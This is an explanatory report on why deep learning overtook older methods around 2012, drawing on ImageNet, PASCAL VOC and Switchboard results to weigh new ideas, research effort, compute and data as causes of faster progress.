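# The 2012 deep learning transition and the returns to AI research

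## What changed around 2012 and three explanations for it

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Its main training method, backpropagation, dates from the 1970s and 1980s, but most machine learning researchers had given up on it by the 1990s. Between about 2010 and 2016, deep learning replaced older methods in speech recognition, then image recognition, then machine translation, and progress on many benchmarks sped up. The best-known result came in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 16.4% in the annual ImageNet image-labelling contest, while every rival's was at least 26%.

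The cause of the change matters for estimating how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Deep learning may have opened up new ideas that were easy to find, more people and money may have gone into the field, or hardware may have become powerful enough to make use of ideas that were already decades old. If a change of method raises the progress that the same effort yields, temporarily or permanently, the field has had a reset, and figures from the years just after it may be a poor guide to normal times. The usual data start in those years. For example, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report on whether AI could speed up its own development, uses image recognition figures from 2012 onwards.

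### Neural networks and the methods they replaced

A neural network performs many simple calculations in units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function called the nonlinearity. What the network learns is stored in the weights. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* uses a network that reads handwritten digits. Each picture of 28 by 28 pixels supplies 784 numbers to the input layer, and the output is a digit from 0 to 9. If the next layer had 30 neurons, connecting every input to every neuron would require 23,520 weights.

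Training means finding good weights. The programmer starts with random ones, runs a labelled example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. Backpropagation then computes a gradient for each weight in the last layer, which estimates how a small change in that weight would change the error. It uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate each earlier layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, back to the first layer. Training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the procedure repeats over thousands or billions of examples. Several people invented backpropagation independently; Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with popularizing it.

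Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of these calculations don't depend on one another. An ordinary processor does calculations more or less in order, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), designed for video games, does many simple ones in parallel. Google's Jeff Dean writes in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that GPUs suit deep learning because it needs only a small set of linear algebra operations and GPUs do arithmetic faster than ordinary processors. Each of the two GPUs used to train AlexNet had 512 execution units.

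Before 2012, most image-recognition systems learned from hand-designed features rather than raw pixels. These features were measurements that a person had decided would be useful, such as how many edges in each patch of a picture ran in each direction. An engineer wrote the formulas, and a general-purpose learning method (often a support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between categories) sorted images by the resulting numbers. Hinton's 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, describe the vision systems of 2012 as complicated, multi-stage and heavily hand-engineered, with learning typically used to tune only a few parameters of the early stages. In a deep network, backpropagation also sets the parameters of the early stages.

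Speech recognition changed first. *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2018 Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, reports that two graduate students using Nvidia GPUs slightly beat the best existing result on a small speech benchmark in 2009. Essentially the same network beat the best large-vocabulary systems in 2010, and by 2012 Google had a production version in Android voice search. AlexNet brought the change to image recognition later that year, and vision researchers quickly abandoned their hand-engineered methods. The transition in machine translation took from 2014 to 2016. Hinton notes in his slides that the 2014 system by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le already beat the state of the art on its one language pair and had taken less than one person-year to develop. If that is right, it is striking progress for the effort, though the person-year excludes decades of earlier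 work on neural networks.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with an idea production function. The version in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology, here the efficiency of AI methods. E is research effort, which can be measured in researchers, spending or computing time for experiments. θ (theta) is a scale factor for how much growth a unit of effort yields. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth from the same effort. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort adds at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. At λ = 0.5, it gives only 41% more, because researchers duplicate each other's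 work or get in each other's way.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. If A and E both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, so the effect of rising effort (λ times the growth rate of E) must cancel the effect of ideas getting harder to find (β times the growth rate of A). Therefore r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If effort grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 15%, r is 1.5. Forethought describes r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and illustrates it by counting papers. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, each takes three times as many papers as the last and r is about 0.63. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7.

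The equation describes smooth progress, so it does not capture a reset. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) faced this problem in *Estimating Idea Production* when they studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. A statistical model that allows only for steady drift and small random movements can give biased estimates on such a series, so they added a term for jumps. They also point out that when A and E both grow exponentially, we can estimate r from the data but not λ and β separately. This makes it harder to test the explanations for 2012, which differ in which symbol changed.

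### What each explanation predicts

A supply of new ideas raises θ or lowers β. The economic theory behind this predates 2012. In the model of Olsson (2000), researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, opportunity runs out when they have filled in all the combinations, and research can escape diminishing returns only through a paradigm shift. *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (Olsson 2005) treats opportunity as a resource that research exhausts in the short run and renews in the long run.

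It matters a lot whether θ or β changed. If θ triples while effort stays fixed, growth triples immediately, then slows as A rises, returning to its old rate once A^β has tripled (when β = 1, once A itself has tripled). If effort grows steadily, long-run growth is r times the growth rate of effort and does not depend on θ, so a rise in θ leaves the field permanently further ahead but growing no faster in the long run. A lower β raises r and therefore long-run growth. In both cases, progress per researcher should jump and then decline. After a rise in θ alone, it would decline as steeply with each doubling of A as it did before, while after a fall in β it would decline more gently.

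More researchers raise E and leave the other symbols unchanged. If this explanation is right, people and money should have arrived before the gains, and progress per researcher should not have jumped. The order is hard to establish because success also attracts researchers. Dean counts more than 32 times as many machine learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009, but growth over nine years doesn't show whether the researchers or the gains came first. The ImageNet contest is weak evidence against this explanation, since eleven teams entered in 2010, fewer entered in 2011, and the big drop in errors came in 2012. Newcomers may still have mattered a good deal for what followed. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that the field's habit of reducing research to verifiable scores on shared benchmarks allowed it to absorb talent rapidly.

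The answer also depends on which researchers one counts. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, narrow measures of effort often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A vision researcher who switched from hand-designed features to neural networks in 2013 increased the number of deep learning researchers without changing the number of vision researchers. The narrow count therefore rises sharply during the transition almost by definition.

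New computing power can enter the equation in two places. Experiments need compute, so cheaper chips raise E even when the staff stays the same, and a headcount misses this. Better hardware can also make old ideas usable. A design that lost to its rivals in 1995 for lack of processing power may win in 2012 without any new ideas. If effort is measured in people, this would look exactly like a rise in θ, so a graph of progress per researcher cannot separate new ideas from new compute. A more direct test is to try old methods on the new hardware. They should work if compute was the constraint.

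AlexNet fits that prediction fairly well. Bengio and colleagues describe it as basically a convolutional network (one that applies the same small feature detectors all over an image) of the kind that Yann LeCun and his collaborators had been developing for many years. Understanding AI compares it with a network that LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 trainable parameters, mostly weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Computing power had been rising steadily for decades, but it could still explain a sudden break. If neural networks gain more from extra compute than hand-designed systems do, they overtake those systems at some point, and the best results start improving faster from then on.

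Larger datasets are a fourth candidate, and they behave much like compute. Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet had 14 million labelled images in nearly 22,000 categories, while an earlier collection of hers had 9,000 images. The contest used more than a million of the ImageNet images. Li's group first calculated that labelling would take more than 18 years, but using Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks cut that to two. Data alone did not cause the change in 2012, because the support vector machines that won in 2010 and 2011 had the same contest data, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one.

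The three explanations probably combined. Li describes 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together for the first time. In Olsson's 2005 model, a larger pool of researchers produces more frequent paradigm shifts. If that applies here, having more researchers indirectly caused the new ideas. Such combinations complicate growth accounting, which divides measured progress into shares due to each input. If a result needed the design, the data and the chips together, removing any one of them would remove most of the gain, so shares measured this way would add up to far more than the total.

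### Hinton's list of what had been wrong

Hinton promoted neural networks through the decades when few others would, and his slides include a post-mortem titled "What was actually wrong with backpropagation in 1986?" The usual complaints had been that the method needed labelled data, was very slow in networks with several hidden layers, and could get stuck in solutions far from the best one. Hinton writes that everyone, himself included, drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed. He gives four reasons instead: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial weights in a stupid way, and they used the wrong type of nonlinearity.

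Better ideas about networks could not have fixed two of these faults, the small datasets and the slow computers. The other two, the initial weights and the nonlinearity, are matters of technique and belong with the new ideas. Researchers at first dealt with the bad initial weights by pre-training, in which each layer in turn learns to model its input without labels, so that backpropagation starts from sensible feature detectors. They also replaced the logistic function, an S-shaped nonlinearity, with the rectified linear unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Bengio and colleagues say that rectified units made deep networks easy to train without layer-by-layer pre-training. They add that some earlier networks had already used such units, so this new idea was partly an old one whose value nobody had noticed.

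Hinton's slides do not list the number of researchers among the faults, but that is natural in a diagnosis of an algorithm and is not evidence that the number was unimportant. Hinton also does not estimate how much each fault contributed. Dean's experience gives some support to the factor for computing power. He wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks in parallel, convinced that using sixty-four processors instead of one would make more interesting problems solvable. He later judged that about a million times more computing power was needed, which computers provided only around 2008. However, neither man measured these effects, and their views are hardly independent, since Hinton's slides praise Dean for betting on computation.

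### Percentage points, log error and reciprocal error

How abrupt the change in 2012 looks depends partly on how error is measured. Equal drops in percentage points are unlikely to mean equal amounts of progress, because getting from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably much easier than getting from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* considers two alternatives to percentage points. One is the logarithm of the error rate, which treats every halving as the same step. The other is the reciprocal, one divided by the error rate, which is the average number of images a system labels per mistake.

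ImageNet's standard measure is top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports an error of 28.2% for the best entry of 2010, compared with 5.1% for the more accurate of two human annotators.

| | Top-5 error | Halvings of error since 2010 | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
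| Best entry, 2010 | 28.2% | 0 | 3.5 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 16.4% | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Human annotator | 5.1% | 2.5 | 19.6 |

Error fell by about as many percentage points from the 2010 winner to AlexNet (11.8) as from AlexNet to the human (11.3). The second step is more than twice as large as the first in log error, and more than five times as large in images per mistake, the reciprocal of error. The same series therefore shows a burst in 2012 and a slowdown afterwards when plotted in raw percentages, but speeds up throughout on the reciprocal scale. The size of AlexNet's jump also depends on the scale. AI Impacts puts it at 3 years of progress at the earlier rate in raw error, 4 years in log error and 6 in reciprocal error.

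The idea production function gives some guidance on which to prefer. Erdil and colleagues advise choosing a quantity for A that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. The share of correct labels is unsuitable because it cannot exceed 100%. Images per mistake can grow exponentially, and its growth rate is the rate at which log error falls. Relative error reduction, the fall in an error rate as a share of its earlier value, is a more readable form of the same measure. From the 2010 winner to AlexNet, it is 42%. But no choice of scale makes up for the short record, because the contest had run only twice before AlexNet entered, and two points lie on a straight line on any scale.

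## Image recognition before and after 2012

The ImageNet contest had produced only two sets of results before AlexNet, so measuring the earlier pace of progress also requires results from an older contest. PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) ran from 2005 to 2012 and tested how well systems could recognise twenty kinds of object, such as cars, sheep and sofas, in photographs from Flickr. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, who organised the contest, reviewed its history and rescored four years of entries on the same set of images.

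### Hand-designed systems

Most strong image recognition systems in the years before 2012 started by describing patches of an image with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) or HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). Both methods divide a patch into blocks and record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each block. A fence, for example, has mostly vertical edges, while a wheel has edges in every direction.

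In 2007 the usual way to classify a whole image was the bag of visual words. Programmers collected SIFT descriptors from many images and grouped similar ones into clusters, each called a "visual word". The system then counted how often each word occurred in a new image and passed the counts to a support vector machine. These counts don't include where each word appears, so many teams also counted words separately in different regions of the image. Fisher vectors, a richer version of this method, keep more information than counts because they record how an image's descriptors deviate from the typical descriptors around each visual word. The Xerox team that won the 2011 ImageNet contest used compressed Fisher vectors.

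Detection means drawing a box around each object as well as naming it. The standard method was the deformable part model, which combines a coarse HOG template for the whole object with finer templates for its parts. The parts can shift relative to the whole, so a horse still matches when its legs move. The program scores the model at every position in the image, and a support vector machine then adjusts the scores based on what else the image seems to contain. Teams led by Pedro Felzenszwalb, who developed the method, were joint winners of VOC detection in 2008 and 2009. They released their code, and many other groups built on it.

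### The pace on PASCAL VOC

VOC scored systems by average precision. For each class, a system ranks its answers by confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of answers so far that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. In detection, a box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

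From 2009 the organisers added new images each year instead of replacing the old ones, so they could score every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test set. The best classification scores rose for all twenty classes over the period, though not in every year. Detection improved for most classes, but the trend was weaker. In segmentation, where a system assigns every pixel to a class, Everingham and colleagues describe the rise in the best score as steady and significant, and the 2012 winner beat the previous year's by about 4 points. More training data explains some of these gains. The main set of training and validation images grew from 7,054 in 2009 to 11,540 in 2011, and the segmentation set grew by over 30% in the final year.

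Image recognition was therefore still improving before neural networks took over, but the improvements came from adding parts to a familiar design. The 2009 classification winner found a finer way to assign descriptors to visual words. The 2010 winner added the outputs of Felzenszwalb's detector, and the 2012 winner added sub-categories, such as different types of chair. When the organisers trained a classifier on the combined outputs of all the 2012 entries, it beat the best single system in each class by only 3.6 points on average. This is roughly what Olsson's model would predict for a field that has used up most of its combinations. However, the contest itself may have been partly responsible for the small gains. Everingham and colleagues admit that slightly improving last year's winner was a good strategy for entrants, and that promising new methods could be discarded before they had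 time to mature.

### R-CNN and the detection plateau

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, judge the same years more harshly. They describe progress in VOC detection from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from ensembles and minor variants of successful methods. They had a new method to promote, but the weaker trend the organisers found for detection is consistent with their view.

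Their system, R-CNN, keeps much of the older pipeline. An existing algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. The program stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size and feeds it to a network of AlexNet's design, which turns it into 4,096 numbers. A support vector machine for each class then scores those numbers, and the program discards regions that overlap too much with a better-scoring one. The researchers trained the network first on ImageNet's labelled images and then on VOC's, a step called fine-tuning.

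R-CNN reached 53.7% mAP on the VOC 2010 test set, against 33.4% for the deformable part model and 40.4% for the best earlier system. A University of Amsterdam system that used the same region proposals, but with SIFT features and visual words, scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% even without a final step that corrects the position of the boxes, so most of its lead came from the features the network had learned to extract from each region. On the 2012 test set, R-CNN reached 53.3%, while the contest winner's published class scores average 40.9%.

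This result showed that AlexNet's success carried over to detection on VOC, which Girshick and colleagues report was vigorously debated at the 2012 ImageNet workshop. But using a neural network did not by itself ensure a high score. Most entries in the 2013 ImageNet detection contest used convolutional networks, and their scores varied widely. R-CNN later scored 31.4% on that test, compared with 22.6% for the contest's winner and 24.3% for the next-best network system.

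### How ImageNet and its contest worked

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built the ImageNet dataset. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. For each category, the team queried several image search engines with the synonyms, with extra words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid online workers then saw the candidate images next to a definition and voted on whether each one contained the object. Some categories needed more votes than others, because people disagree more about whether an image shows a Burmese cat than about whether it shows a cat. At least ten workers voted on a trial batch from each category, and an algorithm used how much they agreed to set the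 number of votes for the remaining images.

The contest used 1,000 of these categories. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled training images and 50,000 more for checking its work. VOC 2012, by comparison, had 21,738 images in total. Each team then labelled 100,000 test images (150,000 in 2010) and sent its predicted labels to a server. The organisers kept the correct labels secret. Each photograph had one official label even if it showed several objects.

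The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline, and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. The list stayed the same after that. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the scale of the dataset hardly changed, but the comparison is less certain for differences of a point or two between 2010 and 2012.

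### The winning errors from 2010 to 2017

The table gives each year's best top-5 error among entries that used only the contest's own training data. The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues, the one for 2015 is from ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview*, and the last two are from a results table that ImageNet published with the 2017 contest.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Relative error reduction |
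|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

AlexNet brought the largest drop in error in percentage points, but the drops in 2014 and 2015 were larger in relative terms. Error fell by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, compared with 9% in the one year on record before AlexNet and 21% a year from 2015 to 2017. Progress did not return to roughly its old rate in 2013, as it should have if AlexNet had been a single lucky jump.

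Other teams also caught up quickly. Eighteen entered the classification contest in 2013, most of them with convolutional networks. Nine beat AlexNet's score, and sixteen beat the 25.8% error rate that had won in 2011. This is consistent with new ideas being easy to pick up and extend. But effort was also rising. The first three contests attracted 21 teams in total, while 24 took part in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The winning error rates therefore show faster progress, but not necessarily more progress per researcher.

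### AlexNet against the earlier trend

AI Impacts found that AlexNet was 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the error scale. The winning errors of 2010 and 2011 are enough to reproduce these figures. Error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, so a straight line predicts 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet was 7.0 points better, which is 2.9 years of progress at that rate. On a log scale, the line predicts another relative fall of 8.5%, to 23.6%, and AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead. On the reciprocal scale, the number of images per mistake rose from 3.55 to 3.88. The line predicts 4.21 for 2012, and AlexNet's figure of 6.10 was 5.7 years ahead. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet's was smaller on all three scales.

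The earlier rate is a weak baseline because it comes from a single pair of results, which can't show how much progress normally varies from year to year. Other entries in the contest give very different baselines. Xerox cut its own error from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, a drop of 7.8 points. Compared with that, AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement looks only slightly better than another good year, although Xerox was partly catching up with the 2010 winner. The best system without a neural network in 2012, a Fisher-vector entry from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. If it is taken as the next point on the old trend, hand-designed systems improved by only one point a year from 2010 to 2012, and AlexNet's lead over it was equal to about 10 years of progress in raw error and more than 12 in log error. The new dog breeds may have made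 the 2012 test harder, which would exaggerate both figures.

We can rule out luck with the test images as the explanation for AlexNet's lead. Russakovsky and colleagues drew repeated random samples from the test set to estimate how much each error rate might vary. The 99.9% confidence interval was 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. AlexNet was clearly well ahead of its time, but we cannot tell from the data whether its lead was a few years or more than ten. Testing this one jump also cannot show whether the later trend was steeper, but the winning error rates after 2012 provide evidence on that.

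VOC supplements the short ImageNet record with several years of gradual gains by hand-designed systems, but its scores do not convert into top-5 error. AI Impacts also tried a longer comparison, based on human performance. Five people with no training took the ImageNet test through a web interface and got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%. The 2011 winner did about as well as the worst of them, and AlexNet was the first system to pass the median. It took at least fourteen years to reach the untrained level, counting from LeCun's 1998 network, and three more to reach the level of a trained human. This suggests a faster pace, but the sample was small and informal, and the starting date is arbitrary, since work on image classification began before 1998 and the ImageNet test was created later.

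### Wrong labels and the floor under the error rate

No system can be expected to reach zero error on a test with wrong labels and ambiguous images. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. On the same images, the 2014 winner made 24 mistakes because the photograph showed several of the contest's objects, often more than five, with little sign of which one was meant. If no system could do better on these 29 mislabeled or ambiguous images, error could not fall much below 1.9%.

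That estimate is rough and probably too high, because a network can learn which object the labellers tended to choose. But it affects whether the table shows a slowdown after 2015. Measured as distance from a floor of 1.9%, error fell by 36% in 2016 and 68% in 2017, so the slowdown disappears. With a floor of 0.3%, the reductions are 18% and 28%, and the slowdown remains. The later results are therefore weak evidence that image recognition had become harder to improve. The evidence for faster progress from 2012 to 2015 is much stronger, since nearly all of that progress took place at error rates well above either floor. Any floor also makes the later relative reductions look smaller than they were, so correcting for it would strengthen the case that progress sped up.

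Researchers later relabelled ImageNet's validation images. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), the new labels remove more than half of the labelling mistakes, and recent models' predictions match them more often than the original labels do. The original labels are therefore a poor guide to which of these models is better. Progress on the original labels was still significantly linked to progress on the new ones, though the link had weakened over time.

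### Tuning to one test set

Scores can also rise because researchers adapt their systems to a particular test. The VOC organisers saw some evidence of this after they released the 2007 test labels, which let anyone try many settings and report the best result. They withheld the test labels from 2008 onwards. The ImageNet organisers did the same from 2011, but they used the same test images from 2012 to 2014, and researchers could compare designs on the same public validation images each year. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined this concern with a new test set.

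Tuning is unlikely to explain gains as large as those after 2012. With 100,000 test images, AlexNet's score was uncertain by only about 0.4 points either way. Choosing the luckiest of the 123 entries that teams submitted in 2014 might gain a fraction of a point, but error had fallen by almost 10 points in two years. Overfitting to the validation images could distort scores more, but it should not improve results on images collected separately. R-CNN's large gain on VOC is good evidence against overfitting as the explanation, because its network learned most of its features from ImageNet and the VOC organisers had collected and labelled their own images. Everingham and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained networks also brought impressive improvements in VOC classification. Neither result is much evidence about the small gains of 2016 and 2017, where tuning could account for a larger share.

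### What data contributed

The winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7% between 2012 and 2014 on the same training images, so new data did not cause that improvement. A few teams also submitted versions that used extra images, which allows a direct measurement of the effect of more data. Adding images from a larger ImageNet release reduced AlexNet's error from 16.4% to 15.3%, which is often reported as its winning score. Extra images also reduced the 2013 winner's error from 11.7% to 11.2%. Both gains are small compared with the improvement from one year's methods to the next.

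The detection contest allows a cleaner comparison, because its training set grew between 2013 and 2014 while the test images stayed the same. The winning score rose from 22.6% to 43.9% mAP. To find out how much of this rise came from the added data, Russakovsky and colleagues compared the scores of systems that teams had trained on each year's data. The Amsterdam team's 2013 system went from 22.6% to 26.3% with the 2014 data and no other changes, and R-CNN went from 31.4% to 34.5%. Adding images from the classification contest raised one team's score by 1.3 points and another's by 3.4. Amsterdam's improved 2014 method scored 32.0% on the 2014 data, compared with 26.3% for its old method. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that each expansion of the data added about 1 to 4 points, and that most of the 21-point rise came from better algorithms. They did not separate algorithms from computing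 power, so some of the gain they attribute to algorithms may have come from faster hardware.

These comparisons measure how much more data helped a system that already had a lot, not how much ImageNet contributed in the first place. Girshick and colleagues say that VOC had too few labelled images to train a large network, so theirs had to learn from ImageNet first. Fine-tuning on VOC images then added 8 points. R-CNN's lead over the older detectors, which learned only from VOC, therefore came partly from ImageNet's additional data.

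## Speech recognition before and after neural networks

Speech recognition has a longer record than ImageNet, with regular tests on telephone calls going back to the mid-1990s. The standard measure is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Researchers had also tried neural networks of almost the same form on speech about twenty years before the 2010 breakthrough, so speech offers a fairly direct test of what the earlier attempts lacked.

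### The older system and the part that changed

Speech recognisers in the 2000s first turned sound into acoustic features. Every 10 milliseconds, they took a short slice of the recording, called a frame, and reduced it to a few dozen numbers. These numbers described how the sound's energy was divided between low and high frequencies, and how that division was changing.

A hidden Markov model represented each word as a sequence of states. A dictionary listed the phones (speech sounds) in each word, and each phone had three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. The model held probabilities for staying in a state or moving to the next, which let it match both fast and slow speech. The states were "hidden" because the program observed only the sound. A "t" sounds different after an "s" than between two vowels, so designers made a separate version of each phone, called a triphone, for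 each pair of neighbours. They then pooled states that sounded alike into "tied states", and a large system had thousands of these.

Each tied state had a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves that describes which feature values the state tends to produce. Given a frame, it returned the likelihood of that frame under that state. Finally, a language model supplied the probability of a sequence of words, usually from counts of how often each word follows the two before it. The program searched for the words W that maximise

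p(X | W) · P(W)

where X is the sequence of features. The Gaussian and Markov models supply the first factor and the language model supplies the second.

The deep network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, as Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain. It typically takes eleven neighbouring frames, x, and outputs the probability of each tied state s given the sound. The Markov model needs the reverse, the likelihood of the sound given the state, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

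p(x | s) = P(s | x) · p(x) / P(s)

The term p(x) is the same for every state, so the program ignores it and divides each output by the state's frequency in the training data. The new system kept the dictionary, the Markov model and the language model. Its network also learned from labels produced by the older Gaussian system, which first assigned each frame of the training recordings to a state.

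### Switchboard from 1995 to 2004

Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. Early attempts to transcribe it got more than 80% of the words wrong. In the first full evaluation, in April 1995, the best system had an error rate of 43%, according to ISIP, a speech group at Mississippi State University. In autumn 1997 the best error rate was 35.1%, but that test used Switchboard-II, a later set of calls.

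Joining such results into one curve is risky because the tests varied in difficulty. The company Dragon had an error rate of 48.9% on the 1997 test, which combined Switchboard-II with CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family. Its 1998 system had an error rate of 30.0% on the equivalent test of March 2000. One year of work can hardly explain a gap of 19 points, so the 2000 calls must have been much easier. NIST (2000), the US standards agency that ran the tests, reported that the best site in 2000, Cambridge University, had an error rate of 25.4%. Dragon's 1998 system was tested on the same calls, so the two can be compared fairly. The relative reduction was 8% a year, which is probably an overestimate because Dragon had not been the leader in 1997.

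Progress was much faster under EARS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2002 to 2004. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues) reports that the joint system of the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI cut its error rate on a fixed test from 17.5% to 13.5% in one year, while its running time fell by a factor of more than 20. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that the error rate on the 2003 test calls fell from 20.4% for the best system of 2003 to 16.1% for IBM's 2004 system.

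Much of this improvement came from transcribed speech that the programme had paid for. BBN's training set grew from 370 to 2,300 hours, and the extra hours alone reduced its error on the 2003 test from 24.6% to 21.5%. New data accounts for 3.5 of the 5.1 percentage points in BBN's list of improvements since 2003, and for about half of the total in LIMSI's list. Much of the rest came from better training methods for Gaussian models, though LIMSI was already using a small neural network as a language model, which reduced error by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

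So progress had not stalled by 2004. The following years are harder to judge because official testing on telephone calls ended. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists a last telephone test in autumn 2004 and only meeting recordings from 2005 to 2009. A progress chart by IBM's George Saon, in *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017), shows no system between IBM's of 2004 and the first deep network. Another sign of a standstill is that the strongest Gaussian system the deep learning researchers used for comparison in 2011 had an error rate of 18.6% on the newer Fisher half of the 2003 calls. BBN had reached 17.9% on those calls in 2004, before it applied its best training methods. The researchers may have chosen a weaker system for comparison, but if seven years of steady progress had produced a better one, I would expect it to appear in their tables. Even if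 progress did stop, the end of EARS explains this about as well as a shortage of ideas does.

### The first large results, 2010 to 2012

Dahl and colleagues (2012) were the first to successfully apply a deep neural network to large-vocabulary speech recognition, using queries to Microsoft's Bing voice search. Their network had five hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 2,048 units each, and distinguished among 761 tied states. Trained on only 24 hours of speech, it transcribed 69.6% of sentences without error, compared with 63.8% for a strong Gaussian system.

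Seide, Li and Yu (2011) then applied the method to Switchboard in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. Their network used seven hidden layers and 9,304 tied states. Its error rate on the Fisher calls was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for the baseline system. Both systems were trained on the same 309 hours of speech, neither adapted to individual speakers, and both transcribed each call in a single pass.

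This drop of about a third, often taken as the size of the breakthrough, did not put the network ahead of the best system of 2004. IBM's 16.1% covered the whole 2003 test, of which the Fisher calls were the easier half for BBN. With 309 hours and one pass, the network matched the 18.6% of a Gaussian system that needed 2,000 hours, several passes and adaptation to each speaker. This was a large gain in efficiency, but it took some time to lead to a new record.

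Hinton and colleagues, writing for groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, collected results on five tasks. The table gives word error rates, except for Bing, where it gives the share of sentences with any error.

| Task | Training hours | Gaussian system | Deep network | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (Fisher calls) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (more hours) | 12.3% | 23% |
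| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The two smallest gains came on the two tasks where the Gaussian system adapted to each speaker. The network was presumably learning some of what engineers had already built by hand into the best older systems, so the Switchboard figure overstates the network's advantage over them.

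### Why the networks of the 1990s fell short

Around 1990, Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, using the network to estimate the probabilities of the states. Tony Robinson did the same with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from frame to frame. Such networks had a phone error rate of 26.1% on TIMIT, a small benchmark that counts wrong phones rather than wrong words, compared with 27.3% for a standard Markov system and 25.6% for a better Gaussian one. ISIP describes a hybrid at a 1996 workshop that reduced error on Switchboard from 64.9% to 59%, but other projects at the same workshop had error rates of about 45%. Hybrids worked, but not well enough to displace the Gaussian systems.

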